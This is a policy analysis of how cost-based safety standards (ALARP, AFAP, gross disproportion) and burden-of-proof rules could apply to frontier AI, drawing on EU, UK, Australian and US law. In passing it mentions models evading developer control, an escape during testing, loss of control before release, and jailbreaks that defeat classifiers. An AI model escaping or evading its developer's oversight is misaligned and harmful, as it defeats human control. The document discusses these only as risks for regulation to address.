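High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties that apply to these systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

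Providers of general-purpose models have a different duty. Since August 2025, those with the most advanced models have had to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and the EU Code of Practice uses the "state of the art" as its benchmark. Article 9 therefore would not determine whether the hypothetical developer must put biological classifiers on its model, though it would apply to a system for ranking job applicants if the developer also sold one.

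The Omnibus also sets a standard that is more closely related to model safeguards. It bans AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The accompanying recital gives examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also be reasonable for the particular system. When a provider has to correct a safeguard that users have evaded, what is reasonable depends partly on whether the provider released the system openly. The recital does not specify whether high cost alone could make a safeguard unreasonable.

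### The case for a reasonableness test

Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, argued that a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" was unworkable because a provider can always add one more measure. In practice, device makers had come to demonstrate that they met this requirement by showing that they had followed the state of the art. The Commission's definition of "state of the art" left it unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it.

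Under such a rule, smaller AI companies would probably copy the largest ones, whose practices can change for commercial reasons. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite a January 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted because of competition from OpenAI. They concede that Google might previously have been too cautious, but they object to competition determining how much risk the public bears.

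Fraser and Bello y Villarino's alternative comes from negligence law, which considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what the precaution costs, and how far it reduces the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of 5 km an hour would prevent many deaths but remove most of the benefit of having cars. HSE does not count benefits that users lose in this way. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also suggest ALARP as a possible compromise between the Commission's and Parliament's drafts. They think its bias towards safety suits AI risks that are unlikely but very severe.

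They also argue that AFAP encouraged device makers to hide their cost calculations. Their evidence is advice from risk management consultants, who told clients who wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to do so in a separate document. StarFish Medical's *ALARP to AFAP, the MDR and ISO 14971:2019+A11:2021* gives almost identical advice. This advice doesn't show how many companies secretly rejected safety measures because of cost. A company might also keep a separate document simply because the rule bars economic arguments from the safety analysis.

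Keeping the commercial document separate from the safety file does harm if the company uses the commercial document to choose its safety measures. A certifier who read only the safety file would then see a technical justification for a decision the company made to save money. Under the British test, a company that refuses a measure because of its cost has to defend the figures, so an inspector can challenge them.

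### The case for excluding cost

Supporters of the stricter rule distrust the people who would decide what was practicable. *ISO 14971:2012 (Anhang ZA)*, from the German device consultancy Johner Institut, asks whether "practicable" means until the manufacturer no longer feels like continuing, would have to redesign the device, or runs out of time and money. It concludes that economic considerations have no place in risk management. It suggests that manufacturers justify, for each risk they leave in place, why reducing it further makes no sense.

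Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge some of this. AI companies have a financial interest in resolving uncertainty in favour of lower costs, and a strict phrase might discourage them from doing so. Strict wording also fits the EU's precautionary principle, which favours caution when the danger from a new technology is uncertain.

The argument against counting cost is strongest for harms to people's rights. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group, and correcting it would cost £1 million. As with disempowerment, preventing this harm would have little or no benefit under HSE's method, so the cost would look grossly disproportionate. To get a different result, someone would have to put a price on discrimination. A duty to make every technically feasible correction removes the need for that price.

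Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that a standard that ignores cost still requires such judgements and only makes them harder to see. Committees that write technical standards end up deciding how much discrimination is acceptable, although their members mostly come from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would have regulators and affected groups help to set the acceptable level instead. This is a good answer to who should decide, but it does not give a value for the benefit side of the British calculation. Gross disproportion is easier to apply to biological attacks or cyberattacks, where an analyst can at least try to count deaths and damage.

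### Reading ALARP into the final Act

Some of this dispute would disappear if Article 9 already contained the British test. Teichmann reads it that way in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026). He argues that providers would have to make a small software change if it prevented a serious failure, but could refuse to spend an enormous sum to address a marginal risk. He relies on the Act's repeated use of "appropriate" and on the phrase "appropriate balance" in Article 9.

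"Appropriate" may well allow a provider to consider cost, but it does not establish how far cost must exceed benefit. For gross disproportion, Teichmann cites only the Act and an article about investment risk, not a ruling by an EU court. The Act's rules for systems that keep learning after release still use "as far as possible", which he treats as a synonym for ALARP. The Commission rejected that interpretation for medical devices.

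Teichmann is more persuasive on how the duty changes over time. If nobody knows how to remove a bias from a system, that bias may be acceptable. Once a technique for removing it is established, the same amount of bias may become unacceptable. HSE takes a similar view of good practice.

### The EU's own proportionality test

EU law limits what a regulator may demand, even where a duty does not mention cost. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies this limit to the tests that providers must run on their most advanced models. Mougan and Morlock work at the EU AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

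An EU measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, which depends on how realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous the test is. It is necessary if no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome. It is balanced if its burden does not "clearly outweigh" its benefit.

Mougan and colleagues compare three ways of testing whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software:

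| Test | What it involves | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code with planted flaws | Low |
| BountyBench | Sets a wider range of tasks in more realistic conditions | Higher, with several systems to set up |
| CyberGym | Uses a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest |

A model that fails the first test is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but passing is only weak evidence of danger because the test gives the model so much help. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the more expensive tests only if there were signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle favours continuing to test until the evaluators have adequate confidence in their estimate.

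"Clearly outweigh" resembles gross disproportion because it lets a regulator require a test whose burden somewhat exceeds its benefit. But the principle limits the regulator, whereas the British duty falls on the company. The principle also takes account of the provider's size and capacity, which HSE disregards, so a start-up could ask for lighter tests than a large company. Mougan and colleagues propose no equivalent of a disproportion factor and describe weighing information against burden as an open challenge. They discuss only tests, so extending their approach to safeguards such as classifiers would need further work.

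### One safeguard under three wordings

The hypothetical biological classifiers cost £100 million a year and prevent 18 deaths, a benefit valued at £36 million. The table shows how the three wordings apply to these classifiers and to two variations. In practice, neither the device regulation nor Article 9 would govern the model.

| Case | ALARP, with a factor of 10 | AFAP, as defined in 2017 | "Technically feasible", read literally |
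|---|---|---|---|
| The original classifiers | Must install | Must install | Must install |
| The only workable design costs £1.5 billion a year | May refuse | Must install | Must install |
| The model is free, and the classifiers destroy 95% of its value to users | Must install | May refuse | Must install |

In the second case, the cost is about 42 times the benefit, so the developer may refuse under ALARP. Expense does not count under the other two wordings, so the developer would have to spend about £83 million for each death prevented. On Teichmann's reading of Article 9, the last column would change to "may refuse".

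In the third case, the developer loses no sales because the model is free. HSE does not count what users lose, but AFAP does. The classifiers cut the deaths the model adds from 20 a year to two, leaving 10% of the risk, but they leave only 5% of the benefit. If biological misuse is the model's only risk, the ratio of benefit to risk falls by half, so AFAP does not require the classifiers. Under Article 9, the developer could try to argue that destroying so much of the model's value was not an "appropriate balance".

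If regulators treat the benefit-risk ratio as a simple fraction, AFAP protects users only against very large losses. The classifiers remove 90% of the risk, so they worsen the ratio only if they also remove more than 90% of the benefit. If users lost half the model's value, all three wordings would still require the classifiers.

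## Proposals to make developers prove they have done enough

Under any of these wordings, the result can depend on whether the regulator or the developer has the burden of proof. The hypothetical classifiers cost 2.8 times their benefit if the model triples an attacker's chance of success, and 13.9 times if it multiplies that chance by 1.4. Suppose the disproportion factor is 10 and the evidence cannot settle which figure is right. The regulator could not prove that the developer had to install the classifiers, and the developer could not prove that it was entitled to refuse them, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

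### Section 40 and the presumption of innocence

In most British criminal trials, the prosecution must prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes an exception. If a duty is limited to what is reasonably practicable, the accused must prove that it was more likely than not that nothing more was reasonably practicable. In *Edwards*, a civil case, the Coal Board had a similar burden and lost because it produced so little evidence.

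In *R v Davies* (2002), a businessman convicted under the Act argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. He said he should only have to produce some evidence that he had done enough, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. The Court of Appeal rejected this and upheld the full burden of proof as justified and proportionate.

The court pointed out that the prosecution still had to prove that the defendant owed a duty and had failed to ensure safety. The defendant had chosen to run a business in a regulated field, and he was most likely to know what precautions he had considered and why he had rejected them. The court also noted that he faced a fine, not prison. Parliament weakened that last reason in 2008 by introducing prison sentences of up to two years for most offences under the Act.

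The House of Lords made the prosecution's task easier still in *R v Chargot* (2008), a case about a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned. Prosecutors had to show that the employer had exposed him to a real risk, but did not have to identify the precaution the employer should have taken. If the same rule applied to AI, a prosecutor could show that an unprotected model exposed the public to a real risk of attack. The developer would then have to prove that none of the safeguards it left out was reasonably practicable.

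### Australia's section 18

Australia's model work health and safety law, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted in some form, writes the test into the statute. Section 18 lists what a duty-holder must weigh:

- how likely the risk is
- how much harm could result
- what the duty-holder knows, or ought to know, about the risk and ways to reduce it
- whether those ways are available and suitable
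- the cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk

The duty-holder may consider cost only after assessing the risk and the available measures. A developer could not set a safety budget first and then look for safeguards that fit it. British guidance leads to a similar sequence, but the 1974 Act does not mention gross disproportion or specify when to consider cost.

The Australian law leaves the burden of proof on the prosecution. New South Wales had previously reversed it, and *Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010) illustrates a risk of doing so. A farm manager died when he drove an all-terrain vehicle down a steep slope, and a court convicted the farm's owner and his company. The High Court of Australia quashed the convictions, partly because the charges had not identified the measures that the company should have taken, which left the company to prove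 that it could not practicably have guarded against risks in general.

Gross disproportion and a reversed burden of proof are therefore separate choices. Britain has both, while Australia has only gross disproportion. A government could also reverse the burden without adopting gross disproportion, and most AI proposals come closer to that.

### What AI developers would have to prove

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer of high-risk AI should have to show a regulator, before developing or deploying a system, that the risks from its work stay below limits the regulator has set. The evidence could include the model's behaviour and internal workings, how the developer trained it, and how well the company handles security and emergencies. Because the limits are fixed, a developer that exceeds them cannot go ahead by showing that further safeguards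 would be too expensive. But a developer below the limits could leave out a cheap safeguard that the British test would require.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) also assume that a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer writes the safety case before a major decision such as a release, and someone else, preferably an independent third party, reviews it. The company's board or a regulator then decides. The developer has to argue that its practices have made the system safe enough, not just that it followed a list of good practices. If it relies on its own safety framework, it must also justify the framework's thresholds.

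Buhl and colleagues illustrate "safe enough" with a yearly chance of less than 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, though they do not recommend that figure. A fixed limit like this can differ greatly from a cost test. With its classifiers, the hypothetical biological model adds 0.002 successful attacks a year, each killing 1,000 people, which is 20,000 times the illustrative limit. If monitoring worked independently of the classifiers and stopped 90% of what got past them, the rate would still be 2,000 times the limit. On cost alone, the British test would allow the model's release once the developer had taken every measure that was not grossly disproportionate.

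A safety case can argue that risks are ALARP instead of using a fixed limit. Offshore oil operators in Britain already do this, and an AI developer could do the same. The developer would then have to include in its safety case the measures it had rejected and what each would have cost.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, propose relying more on lawsuits than on a regulator's permission. They argue that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, even where an industry's custom falls short of it, so a voluntary standard such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework could already carry legal weight. They therefore recommend that developers document, from early in development, how they identify risks and why they accept particular trade-offs. These records would help a careful company defend itself and help outsiders check its claims.

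This proposal would mainly give both sides better evidence. It leaves the burden of proof largely where it is, because an American plaintiff normally has to prove negligence. The standard is also ordinary reasonable care, so if a court weighed only the classifiers' £100 million cost against their £36 million benefit, the developer could decline to use them. A court could also act only after harm had occurred and someone had sued, which is of little use against a catastrophe that the company could not pay for. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear power in the United States, where the law caps operators' liability at the insurance available, however much damage an accident does.

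Other proposals would require proof earlier than release. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safeguards to use if the US government took over AGI development. The project would have to present a safety case before each new stage, and a board of technical experts would have binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. Requiring them at that point makes sense for loss of control, since a model can escape before its developer releases it. But if a company approves its own safety case, it only has to convince its own staff.

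### The laws and bills

None of the main American laws and bills on catastrophic AI risk uses gross disproportion. They also differ on who has to prove what.

| Law or bill | Standard | Who has the burden of proof | Who can stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The state | No specific power | In force since January 2026 |
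| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's | The state | No specific power | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) | The model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, to justify an emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | Not passed; one sponsor is revising it |
| Senate "duty of care" | Reasonable precautions, undefined | Apparently the developer | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | No agreed text reported |
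| Anthropic's draft bill | No release or use that poses an imminent risk of major harm | The Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Private draft |

California's law holds developers to their own promises, so one that promised little and kept its word would comply even if it had rejected a cheap and effective safeguard. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Even under the original version, the state would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable.

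Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

That comparison differs from the British one, which weighs the cost of the classifiers against the harm they prevent. Suppose the hypothetical model brings its users benefits worth £1 billion a year and, without classifiers, causes £40 million of expected harm. Its benefits easily outweigh the risk, so it could meet the FRONTIER Act's definition without classifiers. Under the British test, at a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must install them. A verifier applying the Act might still demand classifiers as part of its own method or under the regulations.

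The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. This burden is lighter than it appears, because the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would conduct the hearing, and the Secretary would decide the outcome. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. But the final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding of imminent risk, so a developer could resume without proving its model was safe.

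The Senate talks came closest to reversing the burden of proof. In September 2026, Reuters reported that negotiators wanted developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Three days later, it reported that companies would have to demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions. The Commerce Secretary could ask for the evidence and send government auditors to test the products. If "reasonable" had its usual meaning in negligence law, the duty would be weaker than the British one on cost. It would still be stronger than California's, because a developer could not set its own standard.

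Anthropic's draft would give the government the hardest task, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before blocking anything. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

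Congress was unlikely to settle any of this before its term ended in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so the Republicans who led the Senate talks lose control of that chamber in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. The original would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her new outline would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and he can veto whatever the new Congress passes.

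### Why the developer should have the burden

Both main reasons in *Davies* apply to frontier AI, and the one about knowledge is probably stronger for AI than for factories. An inspector can look at an unguarded machine and ask an engineer what a guard would cost. To assess a classifier, the inspector needs the rate at which it misses dangerous requests, the methods testers used to evade it, and the results of trials on unreleased models. Anthropic did not publish the miss rate when it loosened its biology classifier. If regulators had to prove that doing more was practicable, a developer could benefit from keeping such figures secret or never collecting them. If developers instead had to prove they had done enough, missing evidence that they could have supplied would count against them.

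The developer also chose to create the risk and expects to profit from it, while the people who would die in a biological attack had no say in that choice. Kierans and colleagues cite a precedent from nuclear power, where an operator can be liable for harm that others cause if its own security was inadequate. A developer would find it harder than a nuclear operator to foresee every misuse, but it does test for the most dangerous ones.

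A government can get some of this evidence without reversing the burden of proof if it gives inspectors access to the developer's records and models. The FRONTIER Act uses outside verifiers for this, and the Senate proposal uses government auditors. But access helps only with facts somebody has already established. If nobody has measured how much help gets past a classifier, an inspector with full access cannot prove that a better one was worth its cost.

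### When nobody can prove safety

A duty to prove that a model is safe could amount to a ban. A developer relying on experience alone would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one was below 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

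Section 40 does not require this kind of proof. The accused has to show that no further measure was reasonably practicable, which is a claim about a limited set of measures and their costs. For the biological classifiers, a developer could produce computing bills, testers' results and estimates of the harm prevented. It would struggle much more with loss of control, because it cannot estimate how much risk most measures remove. But if a measure is cheap, the developer can avoid the argument by adopting it.

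A government that wants to ban unproven systems can do so by setting a fixed limit. It should then defend the ban openly, because developers will not be able to meet the limit by working harder on their safety cases.

### Advantages for large companies

Writing a safety case costs a small developer almost as much as a large one, so requiring one from every developer could drive out smaller competitors. The bills exempt smaller developers to avoid this. The FRONTIER Act would require outside verification only for companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

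Because a company must pass both thresholds, a laboratory that spent $20 billion before selling anything would be exempt from verification, however dangerous its models. It would not even have to publish a safety framework, since that duty applies only above $50 million in revenue. Anthropic's approach is better because the danger comes from the model, and spending on development is a better guide to that danger than sales. According to Baker Botts, the earlier policy framework on which Anthropic's bill builds covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

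### Paperwork in place of safety

A company can write a convincing document about an unsafe system. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, which a competent safety case would probably have revealed.

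Critics argue that safety cases can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues cite this criticism and accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. The danger of false assurance is greater for AI because few outsiders know enough about frontier models to find the weak points in a developer's argument.

The verifier's incentives matter as much as the developer's. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives the verifier a good reason not to approve a weak argument. But the developer would choose its verifier, and injured people could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A government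 could reduce the developer's influence over the verifier by assigning verifiers itself.

### Criminal liability under a vague standard

A developer's executives could reasonably object to facing prison for misjudging a disproportion factor that no court has fixed. A factory manager can usually consult recognised good practice, but frontier AI has none. If the law also followed *Chargot*, prosecutors would not have to identify the missing safeguard, and the executives would be in much the same position as the company in *Kirk*.

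The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem. Its prison sentences, of up to ten years, apply only to someone who wilfully breaches an emergency order or causes another person to do so. The order must describe the restrictions and set a timetable, so the people bound by it know what they must not do.

The same approach could work with gross disproportion. Before a release, the developer would have to satisfy a regulator that no further safeguard was reasonably practicable. If it failed, the release would be delayed. If the regulator ordered a particular safeguard and the developer released the model without it, a prosecutor would have to prove the breach in the ordinary way. The developer would still have to produce the evidence that only it holds, but nobody would go to prison for misjudging whether a further safeguard was reasonably practicable.

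## Whether the test suits a technology this poorly understood

A developer seeking a regulator's approval before release can only present evidence about dangers that somebody has thought of. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) looked for unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They found that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and that new safety practices often conflict with or even undermine established methods. They also warn that researchers may have barely explored the stages where few problems are listed. Enforcement can help where companies neglect methods that experts agree on, but it cannot fill gaps in the science.

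### Dangers missing from the list

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that a list of known hazards is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025. They compare frontier development to crossing a minefield, where a company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and somehow avoid the ones it still cannot detect. Most of the frameworks dealt with detectable hazards, but hardly any allowed for undetectable ones.

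Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because nobody understood the danger well enough. It also promised to make a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a developer may set a danger aside after showing that the risk is small, but that failing to understand the risk is not a valid reason to do so.

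Companies have since replaced some of these frameworks. The three writers were also not lenient judges, since they think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence. But Stelling and colleagues, who scored the companies by a different method, also found almost no commitment to searching for unfamiliar risks.

HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where an analyst knows what could go wrong but not how likely or how bad it would be, from ignorance, where the analyst does not know that the danger exists and cannot discover it by calculation. To deal with ignorance, HSE recommends consulting people from many disciplines and exposing its reasoning to outsiders early. AI developers make this less effective when they keep their test results secret.

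Incidents can also add risks to the list. Collman and colleagues explain that when investigators in the oil industry find an unrecorded risk, the company documents it and either plans a remedy or has managers formally accept it. After July's attack on Hugging Face, no AI developer could plausibly call an escape during testing unforeseeable.

The British duty covers only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, so it cannot require a safeguard designed for a danger nobody has imagined. It can still require safeguards that work against many dangers at once. Suppose it costs a developer £2 million a year to be able to withdraw any model within an hour. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must pay for this if it prevents at least £200,000 of expected harm a year, equivalent to one death every ten years. Known dangers alone would probably justify that. If not, it would be enough for the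 safeguard to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an unforeseen accident that would kill 1,000 people. A developer that admits its list of dangers is incomplete could hardly rule out a benefit of that size.

The argument does not extend to expensive measures. A pause costing £1 billion a year would have to prevent 50 deaths a year, and a regulator could not attribute that many deaths to dangers it could not describe.

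### Estimates that suit the estimator

Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit on risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. Gross disproportion gives them a similar incentive and more opportunity to act on it, because the developer estimates the cost as well as the risk. Doubling the estimated cost and halving the estimated benefit would quadruple the ratio, raising it from 2.8 to about 11 for the hypothetical biological classifiers. Either change might not look extreme to an inspector.

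Banks have already had this kind of trouble with complicated models. Di Francesco and colleagues quote a Bank of England review of the 2008 financial crash, which said that mathematical sophistication ended up "providing false assurance". The banks' models had taken too little account of extreme events and of the connections between risks. British rules now require banks to have their models checked by people independent of those who built them.

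The sensitivity analysis that HSE expects can reveal when a refusal depends on a few convenient figures. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although a thorough search that keeps finding nothing is some evidence of safety. The less anyone knows about how likely an event is, the more cautious HSE's assumptions become. At the extreme, it assumes that the event will happen and considers only the consequences. For example, a chemical that might cause cancer gets the same strict controls as one that does.

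Taken literally, that assumption would mean that the cost test ruled out almost no safeguard. If a regulator treated an attack that killed 1,000 people as certain to happen this year, preventing it would be worth £2 billion, and at a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £20 billion. HSE acknowledges that worst cases can be unrealistic and lead to disproportionate costs, so it asks for credible scenarios. The developer and the regulator would then argue about which scenarios were credible. That would still be better than arguing about probabilities, because outside experts can judge whether a sequence of events makes sense more easily than they can check a probability of 0.3%.

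Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them. The British test already works this way, since a cost-benefit analysis cannot show by itself whether the test is met. This leaves more to judgement, which HSE concedes can make ALARP decisions difficult.

A risk assessment can be careful without using probabilities. In 1993 HSE assessed crowd safety at Pinner Fair, which brought about 50,000 people into a few London streets. Its staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the rides, compared what they saw with codes of practice, and considered the views of residents and the police. They then ranked the risks on a five-point scale. The organisers made a series of changes, and a second study a year later found significant improvements. An AI developer could rank its safeguards in a similar way, using test results and incident reports.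 Its task would be harder than HSE's, because HSE's staff could see the crowds and knew that the fair would return the next year.

Collman and colleagues would still insist on numbers, even if some are guesses, because publishing a number lets other people challenge it. This is a good reason for a company to publish the calculation along with the judgement, since critics have much less to examine if it only calls a risk "low".

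### Judgements that expire

A decision about how to use a model can become wrong without any change in the model. Di Francesco and colleagues found this in their study of weld inspection, where a model screens the X-rays and a person checks the ones it flags as most serious. If all the defects are porosity (trapped gas), this combined method is the best choice when more than 82.4% of welds are sound. If all the defects are cracks, the threshold is 87.2%. A contractor with 85% sound welds would therefore need a different inspection method if its defects changed from porosity to cracks.

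Conditions change faster for a frontier model. Attackers share new jailbreaks, customers connect the model to new tools, and safeguards become cheaper. The computing cost of classifiers, for example, fell 29-fold in about a year. HSE tolerates a risk only if somebody reviews it periodically, but it does not say how often, beyond "a suitable interval".

For AI, a regulator could base the interval on how clearly a safeguard failed the cost test. Suppose a developer refuses a safeguard that costs 28 times its benefit, and the limit is 10 times. The table shows what happens if the model's growing abilities double the benefit every six months.

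| Time since the refusal | Ratio if the cost stays the same | Ratio if the cost also halves every six months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 28 | 28 |
| 6 months | 14 | 7 |
| 12 months | 7 | 1.75 |

If the cost stays constant, the refusal stops being valid after about nine months. If the cost is falling too, the refusal is valid for less than five months. These rates are invented, but a developer could estimate its own rates from past models and set a date when each refusal expires. A safeguard that cost 1,000 times its benefit could wait much longer for its next review.

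Some events should trigger a review before that date, such as a universal jailbreak, a surprising test result, a new tool that lets the model act on other computers, or a competitor's cheaper safeguard.

A review is useful only if the developer can act on it. HSE notes that inspecting a critical component more often makes engineers surer of its chance of failing, but does not reduce that chance unless somebody repairs the component. Reviews therefore do little about copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, because the developer cannot change or recall them. Developers also should not use the prospect of a review as an excuse for waiting. HSE describes using the need for more information to postpone a decision as "paralysis by analysis".

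### Small risks that add up

The cost test is applied to one safeguard at a time, so a developer could be allowed to refuse every safeguard and still leave a dangerous system. Suppose a model creates 30 separate dangers, each causing two expected deaths a year. Removing any one of them would be worth £4 million and cost £50 million, or 12.5 times as much. If the test requires only safeguards that cost up to 10 times their benefit, the developer could refuse all 30 and go on causing 60 expected deaths a year.

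This is partly a misuse of the test, because HSE tells duty-holders to consider the "full picture" and not to assess hazards in isolation. In the example, a single monitoring system might halve all 30 dangers for £200 million a year. That would be 100 times the benefit of halving any one danger. But the system would prevent 30 deaths in total, worth £60 million, so it would cost 3.3 times its benefit and the developer would have to install it.

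Adding up the risks of the separate parts may not be enough either. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* warns that joining separate systems can increase the risk, so the designer of a complex plant must consider the plant as a whole. Similarly, models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dangerous biological text could still use such text when it was supplied in a prompt. A developer that tested only the filtered model would miss what it could do with a search engine.

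A developer could also make the risk look small by assessing each version of a model separately, since each may be on sale for only a few months. HSE closed a similar loophole for employers, who might have regularly dismissed and replaced workers so that no individual spent long near a hazard. It assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, however often the real workers change. An AI regulator could likewise assess the risk from a year of the developer's service, whichever versions the developer sold in that time.

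If every reasonably practicable measure is in place and the total risk is still too high, only an upper limit on risk can stop the developer. Training slides from the Ministry of Defence (2019) say that a project's criteria for tolerable risk should allow people to assess the combined risk of the whole system. HSE has proposed numerical limits only for very restricted categories of risk, and none was written for AI models. A limit for each company would not cap the industry's total risk, since ten developers could each stay just below it. The government would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it between the developers.

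An upper limit also raises the problem of an incomplete list of dangers again, because a total that omits unknown dangers is too low. Collman and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the chance that they have missed something, but nobody has a tested way of making that estimate for frontier models.

### Documents that confirm a decision

According to Haddon-Cave's review, the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case took more than 30 years of flying as proof that the design was safe. Their independent adviser approved the work without checking it properly.

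Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They think AI safety cases could end up doing this because so many concentrate on the moment of release. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and argues that it is therefore safe. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one of many steps in showing that it is safe.

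The proposed remedy is to begin the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the developer retires the system. Starting early can also change the result of the British test, because a developer that first considers its options at release may find that some, such as filtering the training data, have become too expensive for the test to require.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because safety cases harm people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues answer that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They describe good practice but do not explain how to make a company follow it.

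Outside reviewers would help, but the Nimrod's adviser was also an outsider, so a reviewer needs enough access to find mistakes and enough authority to delay the release. Some AI researchers would go further and give the regulator a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history calls for caution, but the idea's main attraction remains that somebody would be looking for reasons to say no.

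OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed tests. The best sign that a process is more than paperwork is that it sometimes changes a decision, so the cancellation is better evidence than any document the company could write.

### What a regulator could use instead

Every alternative also requires some knowledge of the risk, though not always the same knowledge.

| Approach | Knowledge of the dangers | Knowledge of probability | Knowledge of cost | Main weakness |
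|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross disproportion | A list | A rough estimate for each safeguard | Yes | Developers can bias the figures |
| Fixed risk limit | A complete list | A reliable total | No | Nobody can show compliance |
| Prescribed measures | Enough to choose the measures | Little | Some, when writing the rules | The rules become outdated |
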